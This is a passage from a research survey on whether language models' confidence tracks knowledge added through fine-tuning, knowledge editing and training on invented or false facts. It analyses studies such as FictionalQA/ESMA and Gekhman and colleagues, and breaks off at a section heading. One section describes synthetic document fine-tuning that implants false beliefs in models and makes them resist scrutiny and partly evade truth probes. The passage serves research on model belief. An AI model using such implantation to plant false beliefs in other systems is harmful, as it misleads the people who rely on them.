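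The kinds of error depended on model size. In a supplementary set of runs, the trained 0.5B model had an omission rate of 99% and an illusion rate of 0%, so it output "no" for almost every question, including those it could answer. The trained 32B model had an omission rate of 5% and an illusion rate of 80%. Much of this difference existed before training. In the runs shown in the table, the untrained 0.5B model output "no" for 85% of the questions it answered correctly, and the untrained 32B model output "yes" for 62% of those it got wrong.

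Some models answered yes less often after training, even though they had learned more of the answers. Qwen2.5-7B's omission rate rose from 20% to 39% and its illusion rate fell from 51% to 36%. Combined with its accuracy, these rates imply that it answered yes to about 66% of the questions before training and 51% afterwards. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the share fell from about 83% to 74%.

Two older models, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, had AUROCs of 0.520 and 0.525 at the start and 0.500 after knowledge training. Their AUROCs stayed at 0.500 even when Fu and colleagues trained the judgement itself. The models' answers did improve, and Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can learn answers without learning to recognise which of them are right. But the models' confidence tracked correctness almost not at all before training, so the results are weak evidence on whether knowledge training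 destroys that tracking. An AUROC of exactly 0.500 in every trained version also suggests that these models gave nearly the same score to every question, since ties count as half.

### Taught and held-out questions

The fullest results are for Qwen2.5-7B. Fu and colleagues taught it the answers to 5,000 TriviaQA questions and kept another 1,000 questions for testing. Ordinary fine-tuning used five passes over the taught answers. They also tried a gentler update, with one pass over responses the model had written. They replaced wrong answers in these responses with the right ones and trained the model only on the answer within each response.

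| | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After the gentler update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taught questions** | | | |
| Accuracy | 68.0% | 87.4% | 96.6% |
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.458 | 0.575 |
| Share of "yes" replies | 81% | nearly all | 68% |
| **Held-out questions** | | | |
| Accuracy | 67.2% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| AUROC | 0.688 | 0.519 | 0.603 |
| Share of "yes" replies | 81% | nearly all | 68% |

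The shares of "yes" replies can be calculated from the published error rates. Before training, for example, the model had an omission rate of 10.9% and an illusion rate of 65.3% on the taught questions. It answered 68% of these questions correctly and said yes to 89.1% of those. It also said yes to 65.3% of the other 32%, so it said yes to 81% of the questions overall.

After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B had a bias score of 0.500 on both the taught and the held-out questions. Fu and colleagues calculate this score by averaging the illusion and omission rates, and make it negative if omissions are more common. A model that says yes to everything scores 0.500, because it says yes to every question it gets wrong (an illusion rate of 1) and never says no (an omission rate of 0). A model that says yes to a random 60% of questions has rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and also scores 0.500, so the score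 alone doesn't prove that Qwen2.5-7B always said yes. But Fu and colleagues also plot the two rates separately, and they describe the model as judging almost every question answerable.

The model learned more answers to the taught questions and answered yes to them more often. But it also began answering yes to nearly all the held-out questions, while its accuracy on them fell by 13 points. Testing only the taught questions might have made the training look successful.

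The gentler update gives even clearer evidence that confidence did not follow knowledge. Accuracy on the taught questions rose to 96.6%, but the share of "yes" replies fell from 81% to 68%. That share fell by the same amount on the held-out questions, where accuracy hardly changed. After the update, the model's accuracy was 29 percentage points higher on the taught questions than on the held-out ones, but it replied "yes" equally often to both.

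The size of the fall in AUROC is less certain. When Fu and colleagues repeated ordinary fine-tuning three times with a larger batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment), AUROC on held-out questions averaged 0.627, compared with 0.519 in the main run. The three repeats differed little from each other, so the training settings probably account for most of the gap. For the same model, AUROC fell from 0.735 to 0.592 in the supplementary runs, and the cross-scale comparison showed the small drop to 0.682. On Natural Questions, a dataset built from real search queries, it fell from 0.629 to 0.585. Only in the main run did it fall close to chance. The repeats did not cover the taught questions, where the main run's AUROC of 0.458 would mean that the model was slightly more confident about the facts it had failed to learn than about those it had learned.

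### Other measures of confidence

Fu and colleagues tested several other measures on the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and at least one got worse, as the judgement of knowing had. Before fine-tuning, the model's answer probability had an AUROC of 0.723 on the taught questions and 0.730 on the held-out ones.

| Measure after ordinary fine-tuning | AUROC, taught questions | AUROC, held-out questions |
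|---|---|---|
| Judgement of knowing | 0.458 | 0.519 |
| Stated confidence | 0.491 | 0.478 |
| Stated confidence, ten levels | 0.567 | 0.529 |
| Answer probability | 0.590 | 0.541 |
| Agreement between samples, by wording | 0.539 | 0.531 |
| Agreement between samples, by meaning | 0.553 | 0.567 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.538 | 0.526 |

Semantic entropy groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. Like agreement and answer probability, it can be measured without asking the model about itself. If only the model's self-assessment had gone out of date, these measures should have kept working. Their decline suggests that the way the model answers has changed. After five passes over short, definite answers, it may produce almost any answer with similar certainty, and then its probabilities and samples would be of little use for telling which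 answers are right.

One method, EliCal, did better, with an AUROC of 0.646 on taught questions and 0.644 on held-out ones. EliCal is an add-on that its developers had trained to express confidence. Its AUROC with the untrained model had been higher, at about 0.81. It also changed the answers, which lowered accuracy on the taught questions to 64.8%.

### Damage to the model in general

If fine-tuning damaged the model, its judgement may have deteriorated along with its other abilities. The drop in held-out accuracy is one sign of damage. In a similar experiment on a different split of TriviaQA, ordinary fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on the GSM8K math problems from 79.8% to 36.8%. But in the main run, Fu and colleagues found that scores rose on two multiple-choice tests, from 68.7% to 71.3% on MMLU and from 81.1% to 84.0% on ARC-Easy, which covers science. The damage seems to have been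 greater when the model had to write its own answer than when it could choose from a list.

After the gentler update, held-out accuracy did not fall, but the AUROC of the judgement still dropped by 0.085, several times its standard error. The drop therefore doesn't depend on a decline in accuracy. The update may still have done general damage to the signals that distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, because the AUROC of answer probability fell even further, from 0.730 to 0.571.

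A lower AUROC on held-out questions doesn't show that confidence failed to follow new knowledge, because the model learned very little about those questions. The equal shares of "yes" replies on taught and held-out questions are better evidence that it failed. If a model's confidence follows what it has learned, the model should be more confident about the taught questions, even after general damage.

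Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's judgement and its factual recall depend on different layers. They scrambled the representation of a question's subject, restored the original activity one layer at a time, and measured how far each restoration brought back the original yes-or-no judgement. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, and the peak stayed near there across six ways of asking for the judgement. Earlier work by another team had located factual recall about a third of the way through. Ordinary knowledge training mostly changed the early and middle layers, while training the judgement mostly changed the late ones.

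If the late layers form the judgement from cues in earlier layers, changing the earlier layers could make the judgement inaccurate. The signal's late location is weak evidence for this account, because a network must compute the next word near its end whatever the question, so any yes-or-no reply might show a late peak. The late signal also appeared whether the model's judgements were right or wrong.

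### Changes in confidence on individual questions

AUROC doesn't show whether a model became more confident about a particular question after learning the answer, and it can fall even when the model did. Suppose a model answers question A correctly with 90% confidence, and gets B and C wrong with confidences of 40% and 50%. Its AUROC is 1. Training then teaches it the answer to B, its confidence on B rises to 45%, and nothing else changes. The AUROC falls to 0.5, because the model is now right about B but less confident in it than in C, which it still gets wrong.

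A paired comparison would avoid this problem. For each question, researchers would subtract the model's confidence before training from its confidence afterwards. They would then compare the average change for questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards with the average change for questions it got wrong both times. Fu and colleagues collected judgements and answers from both versions of the model but report group-level measures instead.

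The paired comparison matters especially with real facts because Qwen2.5-7B could answer 68% of the taught questions before training. If its confidence rose on the newly learned facts but fell on those it already knew, the average could hide the rise. For the gentler update, the two changes would have to offset each other by coincidence, since the share of "yes" replies ended up the same as on the held-out questions, but the published figures do not rule this out.

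### Confidence after knowledge editing

Knowledge editing methods change particular facts in a model, usually by altering a small part of its parameters. One of these methods, MEMIT, changes several middle layers so that the model produces chosen answers. Fu and colleagues used it to write 200 facts into a model. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64.0%, while the judgement's AUROC went from 0.594 to 0.553. On 1,000 held-out trivia questions, accuracy went from 63.3% to 62.7% and AUROC from 0.726 to 0.709.

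Neither decline in AUROC is convincing evidence of the same loss of tracking, although Fu and colleagues present it that way. The model got only seven of the 200 facts right before editing (3.5%), so the starting AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.1. The fall on held-out questions is also small enough to be chance. The AUROC of 0.553 after editing is more useful. By then the model had learned roughly 128 of the facts but not the other 72, and its judgement hardly distinguished the two groups.

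No other team seems to have repeated the judgement-of-knowing test after fine-tuning on real trivia. Research on knowledge editing offers related evidence, though it measures confidence differently. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) compared answer probability with accuracy in ten models. One example edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship from the United States to Syria. The researchers tested each edited fact with the wording used for the edit and with a paraphrase, because a model could pass the test in the original wording by memorising a string of words.

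ROME, an editor that also rewrites the weights of a middle layer, raised accuracy on paraphrased questions more than it raised answer probability. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 67.3%, and average answer probability from about 9% to 52%. The gap between probability and accuracy shifted towards underconfidence in all ten models on this dataset. On questions with the original wording, Llama-3.2-3B reached 97.5% accuracy and an average probability of about 92%. Editing stops once the new answer is likely enough, and Hasegawa and colleagues suggest this may be why probability lags behind accuracy.

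Confidence followed the new knowledge here, but not fully. As with other knowledge training, some increase in answer probability was nearly certain. The comparison is also between different answers, because the figures before editing are for the true answer and those after are for the false one. The Qwen models had zero accuracy on both datasets before editing, which probably reflects the test's format more than what they knew.

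Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, came closer to testing whether an edited model knows its new fact. They changed 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three editors, then asked the model to choose between its old answer, the new answer and "uncertain". On open-ended questions, the model gave the exact new answer 78.0% of the time after editing with AlphaEdit, 72.5% with RLEdit and 58.5% with UltraEdit, compared with 18.1% before editing.

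The models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose the new answer less often than the unedited model, and chose "uncertain" much more often. In what appears to be a version of the test without "uncertain", the RLEdit model chose the new answer in 41.9% of cases and the UltraEdit model in 37.3%, slightly more than the unedited model's 33.7%. The AlphaEdit model chose it in 79.4% of cases, about the same as its rate on open-ended questions. However, AlphaEdit also reduced performance on standard benchmarks as the number of edits grew.

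Gu and colleagues conclude that RLEdit and UltraEdit teach a model to repeat an answer without replacing what it believes. A model that produces an answer but picks "uncertain" when that answer is among the choices resembles one that makes omissions, but a simpler possibility is that the edit works for the kind of question used to make it and carries over poorly to multiple choice. In either case, the model did not always endorse the new answer it produced.

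In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) instead tested unedited facts. Anand gave Qwen2.5-7B a passage that could contradict its remembered answer and measured how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other. Anand then ranked these decisions from most to least confident, calculated the error rate as more of them were included, and averaged those rates. If confidence is informative, the errors come late in the ranking and the average is low.

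After 1,000 edits by cautious fine-tuning, the average error rate rose by 0.107, while accuracy on MMLU stayed at 62.75%. Random weight changes of the same size raised the error rate by only 0.005. Even random changes severe enough to cut MMLU accuracy to 37.25% raised it by less than the edits did, 0.088. The cautious fine-tuning did, however, make the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. MEMIT had a similar effect on confidence, raising the error rate by 0.102, with less harm to text prediction and a small loss on MMLU. In a second model, Mistral-7B, the size of the effect varied threefold with the order of the edits.

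These results concern the choice between memory and a document, so they don't directly test whether a model can report what it knows. But they support the idea that adding facts can disturb confidence on unrelated questions without an obvious loss of ability. They also suggest that which facts are added may matter little. In a smaller test with 100 edits and more aggressive fine-tuning, Anand trained the model to answer each question with the answer to a different one. The spread of the model's preferences shrank to 45% of its original size, compared with 49% when the model learned the intended answers.

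## Training models on invented and false facts

Real trivia complicates tests of confidence because the model's earlier training data usually included the subject, and the model can often already answer the question. Invented facts were not in that data, so nearly every correct answer after training on them must come from the experiment. The invented names are also equally unfamiliar at the start, so the subjects don't differ in fame.

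Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, considered using invented facts but decided against it because they might behave differently from real ones. Both ways of making up a fact give some reason for this worry. One is to invent the subject. An invented person appears nowhere in the pretraining data, whereas even an obscure real person usually appears somewhere, so the model may store facts about the two differently. The strange name could also mark the fact as something from the latest training. The other way is to attach a false claim to a real subject, such as a wrong birthplace for a well-known actor. The training then has to suppress an old answer as well as add a new one, and any damage to the model's confidence might come from suppressing the old answer.

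Gekhman and colleagues instead used real facts that their model never got right in repeated attempts. That suits a study of how models learn, but it doesn't show how familiar the model was with each subject. In a study of confidence, familiarity is the main alternative to knowledge as an explanation, so ruling it out seems worth making the test less realistic, as long as someone also runs the test on real facts.

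### The FictionalQA test

Park and colleagues ran such a test with FictionalQA, a set of question–answer pairs about fictional events that Kirchenbauer and colleagues released in June 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on half of the pairs for ten epochs. Accuracy rose from 1.45% to 51.64%. Type-2 d′, which measures how well the model's "yes, I know" replies separate its right answers from its wrong ones, went from 0.23 to 0.20.

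The starting value of 0.23 means little, because the untrained model's few correct answers were probably accidental matches. The value after training is more informative, because the model was then right about half the time. Its replies still barely distinguished the questions it got right from those it got wrong. For example, it would have a d′ of 0.20 if it said yes to 54% of the questions it answered correctly and 46% of those it answered wrongly.

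This fits the results on real trivia, where accuracy also rose without the judgement of knowing improving as much. But Qwen2.5-1.5B's judgement of knowing was already weak before any extra training, when its d′ on ordinary TriviaQA questions was also 0.20. The test therefore doesn't show that new facts are harder for a model to report on than old ones.

Park and colleagues then used their method, ESMA, to train the same model to judge its own knowledge. They trained it only on TriviaQA questions and never asked whether it knew about the fictional events. When they tested the model on the invented facts again, accuracy was still 51.09%, but d′ had risen to 0.65. They conclude that ESMA connects a model's reports to newly acquired knowledge, independently of familiarity cues.

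### How ESMA works

ESMA stands for Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment, where metacognition means judging one's own knowledge. An evolution strategy uses trial and error to find which direction to move each parameter in, whereas ordinary fine-tuning calculates the direction.

In each round, Park and colleagues make 32 copies of one model and add a small random number to every parameter of each copy. The numbers are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001. Each copy answers 256 TriviaQA questions and, in separate conversations, says yes or no when asked whether it knows each answer. The reward for each question depends on both the answer and the yes or no.

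| | Replies "yes, I know" | Replies "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 2 | 1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

The reward is one point for a correct answer plus one point for an accurate report. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, replying yes earns 2p on average, while replying no always earns 1. The best policy is therefore to reply yes when p is above one half.

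The method next converts the copies' rewards into standard scores, by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. It updates the original parameters θ as follows:

θ(new) = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the random noise used to make copy i, Fᵢ is that copy's standard score, and α is a step size of 0.0005. Suppose there were only three copies, with average rewards of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their standard scores would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the model would move towards the third copy's noise and away from the first's, and the second's would have no effect. Park and colleagues repeat the update for 750 rounds.

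The point for a correct answer is necessary. Rewarding only accurate reports taught the model to respond "I don't know" to every factual question, so its reports of ignorance were accurate but it answered almost no questions correctly. A smaller step size prevented this collapse, but accuracy still fell from 42.86% to 35.69%.

### Results on ordinary trivia

On TriviaQA, ESMA raised d′ to about 0.9 or 1.0 in all five small models in the main comparison. Park and colleagues also tried several other training methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the correct yes-or-no reply. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make rewarded outputs more likely. Calibration tuning is meant to make the model's stated confidence match its accuracy.

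| Qwen2.5-1.5B on TriviaQA | Type-2 d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.20 | 42.86% |
| PPO | 0.31 | 42.87% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.40 | 38.82% |
| Calibration tuning | 0.43 | 41.77% |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 42.81% |
| ESMA | 0.93 | 41.86% |

The rise from 0.20 to 0.93 may exaggerate how much the model's discrimination improved. When Park and colleagues scored the probability of "yes" instead of the reply, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.75. If confidence followed two bell curves of equal width, those AUROCs would correspond to d′ values of about 0.63 and 0.96. On that assumption, the untrained model's probabilities already contained much information that was missing from its replies, and roughly half of ESMA's gain came from making the replies match the probabilities more closely.

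The improvement carried over to other question sets. Without further training, d′ rose from 0.30 to 1.12 on FreebaseQA, from 0.19 to 0.79 on Natural Questions and from 0.39 to 0.66 on WebQuestions. It also carried over to a different prompt, which let the model either answer or respond "I don't know". With that prompt, the agreement between answering and being right rose from 52% to 65%. These results suggest that the model did not just learn a trick specific to TriviaQA or to one prompt.

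ESMA also changed what some models could answer, which complicates comparing them before and after training. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 36% to 51%. The 1.5B model's accuracy hardly changed, so its comparison is cleaner. Park and colleagues used this smaller model for the invented facts.

On FictionalQA, PPO and GRPO reduced accuracy to almost zero before the model's reports measurably improved, so the model had no new knowledge left to report on. Supervised fine-tuning and calibration tuning have no corresponding results. ESMA's d′ of 0.65 therefore can't be usefully compared with another method's score, and it is unclear whether a simpler method would have done as well.

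### How often the model said yes

Park and colleagues do not give the share of "yes" replies on FictionalQA, but their other figures determine it closely. They report agreement, the share of questions on which "yes" went with a right answer or "no" with a wrong one. If a is accuracy, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, then

agreement = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

d′ also depends only on h and f, so both rates can be calculated from the two published numbers. A check on TriviaQA, where the share of "yes" replies is known, reproduces the published d′.

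The original model's confidence matched the correctness of its answers 76.18% of the time. The two trained versions had rates of 53.92% and 48.97%, apparently for the first and second respectively. Neither could have reached the original model's rate with its accuracy and d′.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B on FictionalQA | Accuracy | Type-2 d′ | Agreement | Calculated share of "yes" replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
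| Original | 1.45% | 0.23 | 76.18% | 23% |
| After learning the facts | 51.64% | 0.20 | 53.92% | 48% or 77% |
| After ESMA as well | 51.09% | 0.65 | 48.97% | below 0.1% |

The second row has two solutions because a model that answers yes about half the time can produce the same agreement as one that answers yes much more often. In both solutions, learning the facts made the model answer yes far more often, at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. In the solution with the lower share of yes answers, it answered yes for about 52% of the questions it got right and 44% of those it got wrong.

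The last row is troubling because the ESMA model must have answered no to practically every question. A model that is right 51.09% of the time and always answers no has an agreement of 48.91%, and the ESMA model scored 48.97%. In a test of 5,000 questions, it would have answered yes to three or four, so one more or one fewer yes could change d′ substantially. Its answers would also be useless as a guide to what it had learned, because it answered no for nearly every fact it could state.

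If the agreement figures for the two trained versions were swapped, the ESMA model would have answered yes to either about 9% or about 95% of the questions. Either rate would be a better basis for d′, but the model would still have given the same answer to more than nine in ten questions. The published figures may also contain a simple error.

The same ESMA model has behaved similarly on other questions. It was right on only 5.89% of Chinese translations of search questions, but the published agreement implies that it answered yes to about 97% of them. On TriviaQA it answered yes to 38%. Its tendency to answer yes evidently varies a lot with the questions, even though the reward trained it to switch from no to yes at a 50% chance of being right.

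A model may answer "yes" rarely or often and still distinguish the facts it learned from those it didn't. AUROC would show whether the model gave "yes" a higher probability for learned facts, even when it answered "no". Park and colleagues calculated AUROC for TriviaQA but reported only d′, agreement and accuracy for FictionalQA.

### Recognising the question

Even if a d′ of 0.65 is accurate, it might not mean that the model can tell which answers it has learned. Park and colleagues trained the model on half of the pairs, and its accuracy was about half. They probably tested it on both halves, and it was right on most of the questions it had seen and wrong on most of the others. If so, the model could have achieved an excellent d′ by saying yes to every question it had seen in training and no to the others.

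Ten passes over a question during knowledge training make it familiar to the model, even if the events in it are invented. ESMA could have taught the model to rely on familiarity. If the model usually gets TriviaQA questions right when they have well-known names and common wording, the rewards favour saying yes to anything that looks familiar. The model could then say yes to the taught half of FictionalQA because those questions look familiar too.

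The missing control is a set of questions that appear in training without their answers. Researchers could randomly divide the invented questions into three groups, then train the model on the first group with answers and the second without, leaving out the third. If the model's judgement of whether it knows an answer depends on having that answer, it should reply "yes" for the first group and "no" for the other two. If the judgement depends on recognising the question, the second group should get as many "yes" replies as the first.

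Fine-tuning on question–answer pairs often trains the model only to predict the answer, so a control that removes the answer would leave nothing to learn from. The researchers would have to train the model to predict the words of the question too, in both the first and the second group. Replacing the answer with "I don't know" would not work, because that would teach the model to report that it doesn't know.

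Simpler tests could narrow the possibilities. Researchers could check whether, within the taught questions, the model answers yes more often to those it gets right. They could also reword each question. A model that recognises the wording should become less confident, while one that detects the stored answer should lose confidence only if the rewording also lowers its accuracy. Researchers could also teach the facts through articles that never contain the questions, so that the names become familiar but the questions are still new.

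### False facts taught through documents

To study whether training can change what a model treats as true, researchers use synthetic document fine-tuning. One model writes thousands of documents that take a false claim for granted, and another model trains on them as if they were ordinary text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach Llama 3.3 70B claims such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

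The method begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true, including background and consequences. A writing model then proposes kinds of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, drafts ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them. The main experiments use 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each model learns one false claim.

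The study compares this method with two others. The first puts arguments for the claim in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Slocum and colleagues had a model write 20 such prompts and kept the most effective one. The second uses AlphaEdit, the knowledge editor that did best in the multiple-choice test by Gu and colleagues. Slocum and colleagues split each description into single-sentence facts so that AlphaEdit could write them into the model.

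They measure what they call belief depth, which they judge by what the model does. First, they test whether the claim affects related tasks and inferences. They might ask the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, since hotter ovens would wear out sooner. Second, they test whether the claim survives scrutiny. They tell the model that it recently trained on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They also ask it to find errors in a text that contains the claim, and have another model argue against the claim over four turns. Third, they look for signs of truth and falsehood in the model's internal activity.

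Prompting and document training both affected related tasks and inferences, but AlphaEdit mostly did not. This is consistent with AlphaEdit's success in the work of Gu and colleagues, who changed short facts and tested those facts directly. Slocum and colleagues tried to insert connected stories, and found that AlphaEdit often inserted one part of a story without the rest.

Of the other two methods, document training made the claims more resistant to challenge. Prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged, while most claims survived after document training, and the document-trained models sometimes tried to persuade the model arguing against them. Slocum and colleagues also taught six false claims to Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and found almost no relationship between how long it reasoned and how strongly it supported the claim.

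| Type of false claim | Example | Result of document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Strong, although the untrained model already leaned towards many of these claims |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Strong under most challenges |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly strong in behaviour, but internally distinguishable from true facts |
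| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Weaker under scrutiny, and internally distinguishable from true facts |

The model trained on the false inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the error in a passage containing the law.

Smaller versions of the experiment, with six false claims each, used Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models supported the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. The researchers could train the GPT-4.1 models only on conversations, and made-up conversations worked well there too. The same team ran all of these tests and had refined its method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so an independent replication would add more evidence than testing another model family.

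How the documents varied also mattered. A model trained only on paraphrases of the original description did about as well on direct questions but much worse on distant inferences. Training on question–answer pairs, as Park and colleagues did, may produce similarly narrow knowledge. If so, the 51% accuracy on direct questions would be a poor measure of how far the model could use the facts elsewhere.

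### Internal signs of truth

The third part of belief depth comes closest to measuring the model's confidence without asking the model for it. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 general-knowledge questions to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. They then gave the model statements made from the implanted and the real answer, and counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the real one as false.

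Document training passed this test for most claims. Prompting also passed, although its effects often disappeared when the model was challenged. The probe therefore seems to detect what the model currently treats as true, whether the basis is in its parameters or in the prompt. Similarly, P(IK) rose when Kadavath and colleagues put an answer in the prompt.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the same Llama 3.1 8B model and used another 20 that they did not implant. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the last one, looking for any single direction in the model's internal activity that separated true from false. The probe still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

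Detecting a falsehood in this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the probe might have been picking up the style of the training documents. The probe responded partly to signs of hypothetical scenarios and of how normal a text was, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web text does. The implanted true claims reduce this problem, because a probe that classified every synthetic fact as false would get them wrong.

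Slocum and colleagues also cite a finding by Krasheninnikov and colleagues that a model's internal activity reflects how recently it was trained on something. A model's judgement that it knows an answer could therefore depend on this trace of recent training instead of on the answer itself, which makes question recognition a more plausible explanation for the FictionalQA result.

### Confidence in a false answer

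After successful training, the cake model should be confident in 450°F, which is the wrong temperature for baking a cake but the one the documents taught. A test of whether confidence follows knowledge that researchers add must therefore use the taught answers as its answer key. Suppose a model learns 90 of 100 false claims and reports 90% confidence on all of them. It is perfectly calibrated when scored against the taught answers, but it would be badly overconfident if scored against the true ones, because almost all of its answers are false.

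False claims about familiar subjects also suit some measures of confidence better than others. A model that knows the usual baking temperature should judge that it knows the temperature both before and after training, even though its answer changes from 350°F to 450°F. Because this judgement should stay the same, it can't show whether confidence followed the change. P(True), the probability that the model gives to a particular answer being correct, is more useful because it should rise for 450°F and fall for 350°F. Judgements of knowing are more useful for invented subjects, where they should change from no to yes.

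The behavioural results in *Believe It or Not* do not measure confidence either. A judging model classified each reply as fitting the false claim or the truth, and Slocum and colleagues left out unclear replies. If 30 replies supported the claim, 10 supported the truth and 60 were noncommittal, the claim would score 75%. This is a sensible way to compare the two answers for most purposes, but it removes many of the replies in which an uncertain model would hedge.

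When asked about events after its training data ended, the original model declined to answer about half the time, saying it couldn't know. After training on documents about those events, it declined 20% of the time. The change is in the right direction, at least given what the model had been taught. But there are no figures for recent events that the documents left out, so the model might have become more willing to answer questions about recent events in general.

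Stated and unstated confidence also differed before training. Slocum and colleagues asked the original model to rate the plausibility of each false claim from 1 to 10, and separately measured the probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. The probability was a good predictor of how well document training would later implant the claim, explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures. The rating was a relatively weak predictor.

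In another test of self-report, Slocum and colleagues told trained models that they had recently learned something false and asked them to identify it. On some topics, a model trained only on the synthetic documents could. But it named the same topic about as often when they told it that the recent information was true. They concluded that the model named the topic because it had become unusually prominent, not because the model had detected a falsehood.

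Adding the web pages made the topic less prominent, as did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model learned to associate with the topic. With both changes, the models almost completely lost the ability to name what they had learned, although they still supported the false claim in most tests. Their ability to report what they had learned had depended on how readily the topic came up.

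## How training on unknown facts damages facts already known

After Fu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B thousands of trivia answers, its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 67% to 55%, even though the training was not meant to change those answers. Several teams have studied this effect directly and report that a model that learns new facts through fine-tuning starts to get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

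Such losses are also a natural test of confidence, which should fall on the lost facts if it follows knowledge.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues ran a controlled test on PaLM 2-S, a pretrained model from Google. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns database entries into questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" To find out which answers the model already had, they asked it each question using ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind. They collected one greedy answer and 16 random samples per prompt, or 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

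| Category | Greedy answers | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The Unknown category seems reliable. Fine-tuned models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions, which were not in their training data. Gekhman and colleagues also tried P(True), labelling a fact Unknown if the model gave the correct answer a low probability of being true. Models later answered many more of those questions correctly. In this preliminary comparison, the model's own estimate was a worse guide to its knowledge than repeated sampling.

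### Accuracy as a model learns new facts

Gekhman and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. They trained the model on each set for 50 epochs, until it reproduced every training answer. The test questions were about people and places not in the training set, so the model had to answer from what it already knew.

The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the Unknown examples beforehand made almost no difference. By 50 epochs, the Unknown examples had clearly lowered accuracy, and larger shares of them lowered it more. When half of the examples were Unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end.

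A simple formula describes the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of Unknown examples that it has learned. If half of the set is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across the training runs used to fit it.

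Overall accuracy understates the damage, because about a third of the test questions were ones the model could never answer. The losses are clearer in models trained on a single category.

| Training examples | Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, best stopping point → 50 epochs | Accuracy on MaybeKnown questions, best stopping point → 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% |
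| MaybeKnown | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% |
| Unknown | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% |

Long training on HighlyKnown facts was nearly harmless, so the number of epochs alone can't explain the losses. Early stopping helps a great deal, but even when stopped at its best point, the model trained only on Unknown facts did worst on MaybeKnown questions.

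Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at naming a company's founder. The drop was at most 6 points on such questions, compared with up to 14 on the kinds in training.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know". The resulting model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, both at the best stopping point and after 50 epochs. But it answered only 59% of questions at the first point and 56% at the second, so it got about 36% and then 34% of all questions right. The model trained without this change got 43% and 39% right. Training on the replaced answers had apparently taught the model to decline some questions that it could have answered.

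### Facts that a model has seen but stored poorly

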